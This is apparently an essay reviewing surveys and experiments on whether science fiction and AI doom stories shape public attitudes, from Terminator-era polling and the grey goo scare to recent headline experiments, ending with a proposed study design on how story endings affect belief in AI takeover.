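Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020, and 1,205 of them again six months later, for *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing it, publicly funding research on it and banning it. They also asked how often people watched science fiction, with four options from "less than a few times a month" to "nearly every day".

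Science fiction viewing had no clear relationship with support for AI in the first survey, and it didn't predict how support had changed by the second. Each step up in viewing was associated with an estimated gain of 0.02 points in support, with a standard error of 0.03. The change among the keenest viewers could therefore have been anywhere from about 0.1 points lower to 0.2 points higher than among people who rarely watched science fiction, so a large shift against AI over those six months is unlikely.

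The results differed for people who often talked about new technology. Among science fiction fans, predicted support was 1.77 for those who regularly discussed technology and 2.65 for those who never did. But among people who regularly followed technology news, fans were more supportive than non-viewers, at 2.89 against 2.30. Brewer and colleagues suggest that menacing films make better conversation than reassuring ones, and that mostly positive news coverage made friendly machines seem more believable. Both explanations are guesses, since nobody recorded the conversations. The combinations of habits they tested explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in attitudes.

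In another American survey, of 1,541 people, exposure to science fiction did predict fear of autonomous robots and AI. About 26 per cent of respondents reported heightened fear of them. The results may differ because Brewer and colleagues asked about support, and a person can fear AI but still want the government to fund research on it.

Nader, Toprac and colleagues at the University of Texas surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022). Given a list of things that AI might be able to do, 228 respondents (19 per cent) ticked "take over the world" and 624 (51 per cent) ticked "replace human jobs". People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely to tick "take over the world" than people who relied on other sources.

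Nader and colleagues did report a link between finding AI in entertainment realistic and believing that AI could take over the world. Of those who found it realistic, 24 per cent held this belief, compared with 19 per cent of those who disagreed. The paper gives a p-value of .005, which would make chance an unlikely explanation. But a standard test on the counts printed beside it gives about .19, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly one time in five. Leaving out those with no view either way, 83 per cent of the people who found fictional AI realistic were also optimistic about AI's future, compared with 64 per cent of the others.

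Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* cites the Texas research as evidence that entertainment "strongly shapes" people's perceptions of AI, but the study's figures don't support a claim that strong.

The Texas team also showed clips from *Terminator 2* to focus groups of students and staff. Only one participant called a doomsday scenario realistic, and it resembled Bostrom's paperclip maximizer much more than the film's Skynet. This person expected an AI that was brilliant in one way and stupid in another to "accidentally turn the world into ash" while trying to optimise some product.

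A survey from February 2024 is a better test of absorption, although it wasn't about AI takeover. Researchers asked 1,015 American adults about two technologies that don't exist yet, uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable. Fiction has shown frightening versions of both. In one episode of *Black Mirror*, a man keeps uploaded minds imprisoned as servants. Yet people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of mind uploading, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale for each step up in viewing. People who felt more absorbed were more supportive of transforming planets and believed more strongly that both technologies would arrive.

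If films caused these differences, they made viewers keener on alarming technologies. But the measure of absorption is rough, because the researchers asked only regular viewers how immersed they felt and gave everyone else a zero. The score therefore partly reflects whether a person watches science fiction at all.

### Easy to picture, hard to believe

Surveys usually ask what people think will happen, which may differ from what they can most easily imagine. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) asked about the two separately. They interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest who were not studying science or technology, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, after ChatGPT had become familiar.

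When asked to imagine a terrible future with AI, the students described uprisings, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. About a third sometimes just named a film and expected the interviewer to fill in the rest. One complete answer was "Like the Matrix!" The students had more trouble imagining good futures. They hoped AI would cure diseases or do the dishes, but they said little about how society might change. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "imagination gap".

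Fifty of the 60 participants brought up science fiction without prompting. Only eight said it hadn't influenced them, and seven of those had brought it up themselves. People didn't have to like the genre to be influenced by it, since only 15 did. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

But most of the students didn't expect the films to come true. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. The students usually thought that films exaggerate real problems and that their worst scenarios might be possible in 100 or 200 years. A few found the films so negative that they became more positive about AI in response.

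This fits poorly with the availability heuristic, which predicts that whatever comes easily to mind will also seem likely. The prediction may still hold for quick judgements, such as a ten-second answer to an online poll, because interviews give people more time to think. One student said that *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* had come to mind first, but on reflection she didn't expect anything like them.

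The later interviews fit the theory better. Students who had used ChatGPT or an image generator relied less on films and talked more about misinformation and jobs, though a few thought AI's rapid progress made the films more believable. Vicsek and Pinter also point out that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film, so a familiar story could reduce concern as well as increase it. Interviews with 60 students can't show how common these reactions are among Hungarians or people elsewhere.

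### Why a correlation isn't enough

Even if every survey found that people who watch a lot of science fiction are more afraid of AI, there would still be several possible explanations. The films might have frightened them, people already anxious about machines might choose films about machines, or an interest in technology might lead people both to watch science fiction and to read about AI's risks. Researchers adjust for factors such as age, education and income, but they can adjust only for what they have measured.

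Surveying the same people twice helps to establish whether the viewing or the fear came first, but it didn't let Brewer and colleagues study the effect of childhood viewing. Most of their respondents had probably seen films featuring HAL 9000 or Skynet many years before March 2020. Any lasting fear from those films would already have been part of their first answers, and the analysis covered only later changes.

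The lack of a correlation doesn't prove that the films have no effect, either. If *The Terminator* reaches people who have never watched it, as it reached the student in Budapest, it could make viewers and non-viewers equally afraid, and comparing the two groups would not reveal its effect. The surveys also put *Star Trek* and *The Terminator* in one category, so a reassuring effect from one could hide a frightening effect from the other. Only an experiment that randomly assigns people to watch different films can separate these possibilities, though it can't easily recreate the effect of living with a famous film for forty years.

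Other influences may matter more. *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”* tested four explanations for opinions of AI on 981 American adults and found that trust was the strongest predictor, ahead of media use. News may also affect opinions differently from fiction. Brewer and colleagues found in 2020 that people who followed technology news became more supportive of AI. Of the stories they examined, 55 per cent presented AI as progress and 33 per cent as something that might run out of control. In a 2024 survey of 1,000 Americans about the presidential election, people who watched more news, especially on television, worried more about AI misinformation, perhaps because coverage of AI in elections was less positive.

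### What people say they fear

In 2019, before most people had used a chatbot, *Scary Robots*, by Cave and Coughlan, reported a nationally representative British survey about eight common ideas of what AI might bring, four hopeful and four gloomy. Only 42 per cent of respondents gave a plausible definition of AI, and 25 per cent thought it meant robots. Respondents knew the ideas about automation best, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than people. They were more excited than concerned about only two of the eight ideas, that AI would make life easier and that it would extend life.

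The number of people who seem to fear an AI takeover depends heavily on how the question is asked. Brewer and colleagues asked 1,936 people for the first thing that came to mind about AI; 56 mentioned the end of the world or machines taking over, and 35 mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet. When the polling company YouGov asked Americans in 2025 whether they were concerned that AI could end the human race, far more said yes.

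| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Brewer and colleagues, 2020 | What first comes to mind about AI? | 3% mentioned a takeover or the end of the world |
| Nader and colleagues, 2020 | Which of these things can AI do? | 19% ticked "take over the world" |
| YouGov, 2025 | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 43% were very or somewhat concerned |

The figures don't show a trend, because the surveys asked such different questions. A poll that mentions extinction may prompt people to worry about something they hadn't been thinking of. When people answer in their own words, most write only a word or two and leave out fears they would admit to if asked about them. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* calls AI "a varied and shifting concept", so two people who say they fear it may have different technologies in mind.

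More people worry about the ordinary, near-term dangers that films about robot wars tend to leave out. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77 per cent were concerned that it could be used to stir up political chaos. About four in five respondents in the 2024 election survey had some worry about AI's role in misinformation.

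*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* compared American attitudes to AI science in 2024 and 2025 and found no improvement, even though more people were using AI applications. Respondents were most concerned that AI science would have unintended consequences. These could range from a biased hiring tool to a paperclip maximizer, so we can't tell whether respondents had a catastrophe in mind.

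Support for slowing AI down is just as hard to interpret. *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) presented polling in which majorities supported slowing AI to protect jobs. Common Dreams reported the same year that 68 per cent of American voters backed a bill to pause AI. Some of those voters may fear extinction, but someone worried only about their salary also has a good reason to support a pause.

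Polls that ask whether AI might wipe out other species are hard to find. Questions about whether AI could "take over the world" or "end the human race" are about people. The nearest questions concern pollution and energy. In a 2025 AP-NORC poll, about four in ten American adults were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, more than said the same about air travel or meat production. They were probably thinking of the electricity and water that data centres use today. These answers don't show how many people expect AI to consume all life on Earth, or how many have heard the idea.

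### The public and the experts

In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions, and it published the results in April 2025. The experts were much more optimistic, with 56 per cent expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Fifteen per cent of experts and 51 per cent of the public were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 39 per cent of experts and 64 per cent of the public expected fewer jobs. The two groups were much closer on accuracy, with about two thirds or more of each highly concerned that AI would give people inaccurate answers.

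Pew's questions give little reason to blame films for the public's gloom about AI. The biggest disagreements are about who will benefit and who will lose work. Whatever films they have watched, an AI researcher with rare skills can reasonably expect to do well out of AI and a call-centre worker to do badly.

In another recent survey, AI researchers and the public had surprisingly similar priorities among AI's risks, though they disagreed more about its benefits. Only 3 per cent of the researchers gave an answer about existential risk when asked what worried them most. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts surveys, in which many researchers gave at least a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. A researcher could hold that view and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

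When people describe their worries about AI in their own words, most experts and most of the public name something other than killer robots. So it isn't safe to assume that the public worries about killer robots while experts worry about sober things.

### The grey goo scare

Grey goo is a rare case where we can see what happened after a story about the end of all life reached the news. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about swarms of tiny machines, reached a large audience in late 2002. In spring 2003, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. But he wrote the following year that he had never used the phrase and that planet-eating robots belonged in science fiction.

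According to Physics Today's *Scholars probe nanotechnology's promise and its potential problems*, grey goo attracted more attention in the popular press than any other concern about nanotechnology, even though scientists widely dismissed it. NISE Network's *Public Perception* reports that researchers and investors feared "nanophobia" would turn people against the whole field.

Michael Cobb and colleagues at North Carolina State University tested this in a telephone survey of about 1,500 Americans, published in 2004. They asked which of five risks was most important to avoid. Foresight Institute's *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004) gives the results.

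| Risk | Share who put it first |
|---|---|
| Loss of privacy to tiny surveillance devices | 32% |
| A nanotechnology arms race | 24% |
| Nanoparticles building up in the body | 19% |
| Economic disruption and lost jobs | 14% |
| Self-replicating nanobots spreading out of control | 12% |

The end of the world came last among the options, even though every respondent had just heard it offered. The Washington Times (2004) welcomed the results, reporting that about 70 per cent of respondents were hopeful about nanotechnology and 80 per cent said they weren't worried about it. Foresight was also pleased, but it had a stake in the results because K. Eric Drexler had helped to found it in the same year he published his warning about grey goo.

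The 12 per cent includes only people who put nanobots first, so others may have feared them but feared spying more. People also knew very little about nanotechnology in 2004, and many had probably never heard of *Prey*. The result may not apply as well to AI, because *The Terminator* has been famous for four decades and people now use AI every day. Still, a frightening story didn't dominate public opinion of nanotechnology, although its backers had expected one to.

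Later surveys found more practical concerns. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology and Public Attitudes* (2005) reported that Americans welcomed nanotechnology but were uneasy about how little research there was on its long-term effects on health and the environment. They had reason to be uneasy, since one researcher told *Physics Today* that if a factory dumped fullerenes, tiny cages of carbon atoms, into a river, it would "probably kill a lot of fish", though she added that there was a simple way to make them harmless.

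Scientists were more worried than the public on these questions. In Occupational Health & Safety's *Nanotechnology Survey* (2007), more than 30 per cent of scientists were concerned about risks to human health, compared with 20 per cent of the public, and 20 per cent of scientists were concerned about new kinds of pollution, compared with 15 per cent of the public. Dietram Scheufele, who ran the survey with Elizabeth Corley, explained that the public wasn't paying attention to nanotechnology. Several years of headlines about grey goo had done little to change that.

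## What experiments show about exposure to doom stories

Surveys can't show whether *The Terminator* makes people afraid of AI, because its viewers chose to watch it. If a researcher tossed a coin to decide who watched it, viewers and non-viewers should be similar in every other way, including ways nobody measured, such as which films they saw as children. Any difference in their fear of AI too big to be chance would then be an effect of the film.

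Most people have already seen films about AI, so an experiment can only measure the effect of one more. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of several such films, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

### Reminding people of killer robots

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, published an early experiment in 2018. It concerned autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners who want to ban these weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of exploiting fears from films. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had found that the name made no difference to public support for a campaign to ban the weapons.

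Young and Carpenter describe the experiment in an article for Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so the films were fresh in their minds, and the other half answered afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's views.

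Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder further increased opposition among the keenest fans.

The experiment randomly assigned only the reminder, so the link between watching science fiction and opposing the weapons is a correlation, with the same problems as those in the surveys. The reminder's effect on fans is better evidence that films can influence opinion, and it makes sense that a reminder would work best on people who have seen many such films. But that effect comes from a small part of the sample, and researchers who compare enough subgroups will eventually find a difference by chance. Reading a list of titles is also a weak substitute for watching a film.

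Young and Carpenter think most opposition to the weapons comes from legitimate fears about them, partly because few respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining their views. Those explanations are weak evidence, since people often don't know where a fear came from. Opposing a weapon is also different from expecting machines to take over.

### Headlines about catastrophe

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction distract people from harm that AI does now, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 participants. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans for the first in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second in May, and 4,800 Americans for the third in June. They preregistered all three,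 meaning they recorded their predictions before collecting the data.

Three groups of participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about AI as a catastrophic risk, another about its present harms, and the third about its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact each would have.

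Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, roughly as if one person in four had moved up by one step. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, ratings rose by only 0.31 points, and the rise was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the 69 hypotheses they had preregistered.

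The table shows what the same headlines did to people's views of present harms. Figures in brackets were not statistically significant after the correction.

| Rating of present harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | (+0.12) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not measured | (+0.36) | (+0.07) |
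| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | not measured | (−0.42) | (+0.11) |

If warnings about catastrophe distracted people, these numbers would be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly missed significance, with a corrected p-value of .051. The effect disappeared in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi are therefore right that the distraction isn't consistent, though a small effect on how seriously people take present harms remains possible.

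The extra concern about catastrophe is harder to interpret. For the capability question, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so a higher rating could mean they thought AI would cause it or only that it could. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but their clearest result still comes from the capability question.

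People in every group rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, even those who had just read five headlines about catastrophe. The University of Zurich titled its release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* after this ranking, and in it Gilardi says that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

### Eight pages of doom

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. Between January and May 2026, 718 Americans each read seven or eight pages of fairly neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

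The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues compared 13 measures of opinion, including whether people might lose control of AI, and combined the results for the two technologies. Twelve favoured the hypothesis that the wording had no effect, and one was inconclusive. A slight effect could still build up over years of reading about machines that think and want things, but a single session can't measure that.

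Another 97 people read the "Doomsday" packet, which contained excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. One passage compared AI's future power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, these readers thought AI was worse for society than they had before, and they had less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if their opinion of AI's effect on society had changed than if it hadn't, which is very strong evidence of a change but doesn't show how large it was.

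The result on safety testing is less reliable because the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading, and in the same order for everyone. If people tend to give gloomier answers to the later questions, opinions would appear to change even if they hadn't. The researchers asked the same question about AI's effect on society both times.

The results were inconclusive on whether the Doomsday packet affected people's fear of losing control of AI. This measure is the closest to a takeover story. One of its statements is that people might be unable to turn off a sufficiently advanced AI. A few pages of warnings can apparently make someone think worse of AI without clearly making them expect it to escape human control. But the sample of 97 was small, and the researchers included this group mainly to check that a single session could change anyone's mind.

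Severin Field tried something similar on experts. In the survey that divided them into those who saw AI as a tool and those who saw it as an agent, Field randomly gave each participant one of four readings: a vivid account of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a summary of the case for concern by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's warning about several dangerous technologies, or a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction.

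None of the readings clearly changed the experts' views, and the vivid scenario did no better than the magazine article. The experts found Russell's piece the most convincing. One respondent complained that their reading offered no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Hoes and Gilardi found.

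### An evening with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

No randomised experiment seems to have tested the effects of *AI 2027*, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* or a feature film about an AI takeover. University of Texas researchers showed clips from *Terminator 2* to focus groups, but had no comparison group. The closest thing to an experiment on the book is a survey at a public event, which also had no comparison group.

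In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk about the book at Harvard, followed by about 50 minutes of discussion and audience questions. Greg Kestin, a physicist at the university, chaired the discussion and raised counterarguments. The two men report the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey before and after the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

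The people who knew least changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised theirs and 2 lowered them.

These people had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and their average estimate was already three times that of AI researchers in 2023. Some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. The results leave out about 90 other people at the event, including 40 who answered only the first survey. Soares, who gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, also had an interest in the outcome. The survey is decent evidence that an hour of argument can influence interested newcomers, but it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the event itself.

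### Feeling close to a risk

A story might need to make people feel that a risk concerns them before they will support action on it. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tested this with risks more ordinary than an AI takeover. The first of two preregistered experiments was about cuts to science funding and included 1,007 Americans. One group spent about six minutes writing a story with an AI system, set in their own life, in which they had to wait 14 months to see a specialist. A second group read a ready-made story about science, and a third used the same AI system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 people, had the same three conditions but was about a cyberattack on satellites.

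The researchers measured how close the risk felt to people and how much they supported policies to address it. The results are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary.

| Effect of writing a personal story | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with a ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
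| Policy support, compared with a ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 | 0.67 |

Personal stories made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount. Compared with unrelated writing, they increased support for protecting satellites much more than support for science funding, where the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected a stronger effect for satellites because the subject is less politically divisive.

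A film is a ready-made story, so the more relevant comparison is between ready-made stories and unrelated writing. Subtracting the first row from the second suggests that the ready-made stories made the subject feel about half a standard deviation closer. The same subtraction for policy support gives −0.06 for science funding and 0.13 for satellites, both close to zero. The comparison is rough, especially because the ready-made science story described a girl whose cancer doctors had cured, not the effects of cuts. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a moving film about the end of the world will produce votes for AI regulation.

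These results also cast some doubt on the idea that people believe stories because they are absorbed in them. Across both experiments, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that personal stories seemed to change attitudes mainly by making the risk feel relevant, and immersion added little. They didn't randomly vary relevance or immersion, so they can't be sure which one caused the change. If relevance does matter more, the death of all life on Earth may be a poor subject for persuasion, because few people can connect it with their job or commute, even though it would affect everyone.

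As at Harvard, effects on closeness were larger among people who knew less about the subject. The same may be true of films. If so, another film about a robot war would change few minds, because almost everyone knows that story. A film about a lifeless Earth might have more effect because fewer people have thought about that outcome.

### What these designs leave out

Five headlines could be more persuasive than a two-hour film about Skynet, because people read headlines as claims about the real world and know that a film is made up. This could be true even though the headlines take only a minute or two to read and the film has music, actors and characters whom the audience wants to survive.

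Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, suggest that scientists have been reluctant to run experiments that simulate future technologies because valid results are so hard to get. They think such experiments may need unconventional, immersive methods. But in an immersive medium such as film, changing one scene is much harder than changing one paragraph of a written story, because it may also change the film's pace, its mood and how much people enjoy it.

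These experiments also don't show how long the effects last. The researchers all measured opinions in the same session as the exposure, when the material was fresh and participants could probably guess what the study was about. The effects may fade within days. They could also grow, because people sometimes remember a claim but forget that it came from an unreliable source. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect, and it would be particularly relevant to fiction.

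The experiments also measured what individuals think, not what governments and funders pay attention to. A person can worry about extinction and job losses at once, but a committee with one afternoon for a hearing on AI has to choose which to discuss. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of the risks of treating AI as human. They list risks to public discourse and governance separately from risks to individuals' beliefs and feelings, though they note that one cause can contribute to both.

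Hoes and Gilardi's results therefore don't settle whether warnings about extinction take money or political time away from present harms. Media and political attention can change even when public opinion doesn't. Carpenter noticed that the phrase "killer robots" didn't change what the public thought of autonomous weapons, but it did seem to affect how the media covered the campaign against them. Finding out whether extinction stories crowd out other problems would require records of hearings, laws and grants, not another questionnaire.

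### Changing only the ending

No experiment appears to have tested how people respond to the idea of AI harvesting living things or leaving the Earth barren. Even the Doomsday packet was about catastrophes for people and society. It wouldn't be difficult for researchers to test this with one story about an AI takeover that has three different endings. In the first, people live comfortably but have no say in anything. In the second, people die out and forests grow over their cities. In the third, everything dies. A comparison group would read an unrelated story of the same length.

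The endings would need to be equally long and detailed, or the researchers might measure the effect of better writing. Afterwards, all participants would estimate the probabilities that AI takes control, that people die out and that all life dies out. They would also rate how bad each outcome would be and say whether they supported policies such as licensing or a pause.

The end of all life can't be more likely than human extinction, so the answers to the probability questions could be checked against each other. If readers of the third ending gave the end of all life a higher probability than readers of the second gave human extinction, the story would probably have made the less likely event seem more likely by making it easier to imagine.

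Severity is harder to measure because many people would rate human extinction ten out of ten, which leaves no room on the scale for anything worse. It might be better to ask how many years they would delay new medicines from AI to prevent each outcome.

The third ending might increase policy support because more is at stake, particularly among people who care about wildlife. It might also reduce support by making the whole story seem so far-fetched that readers stop believing the takeover as well. If both happened, the effects could cancel out, so the researchers would need to measure separately how likely and how severe readers think the outcome is.

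The experiment would have to be large, because two endings to the same story probably differ less in their effects than a story and no story. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,570 people per group. The study would need about 4,700 people for the three endings, roughly as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third experiment, and about 6,300 with the comparison group included. The researchers would need to recruit more than that to question people again a month later, since some won't come back.

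Researchers could test how the idea of being harvested affects people by adding a second version of the third ending. In one version, waste heat from the machines' factories kills everything. In the other, the machines take living things apart for materials. Both leave the same barren planet, so any difference in people's reactions would come from the thought of being used.
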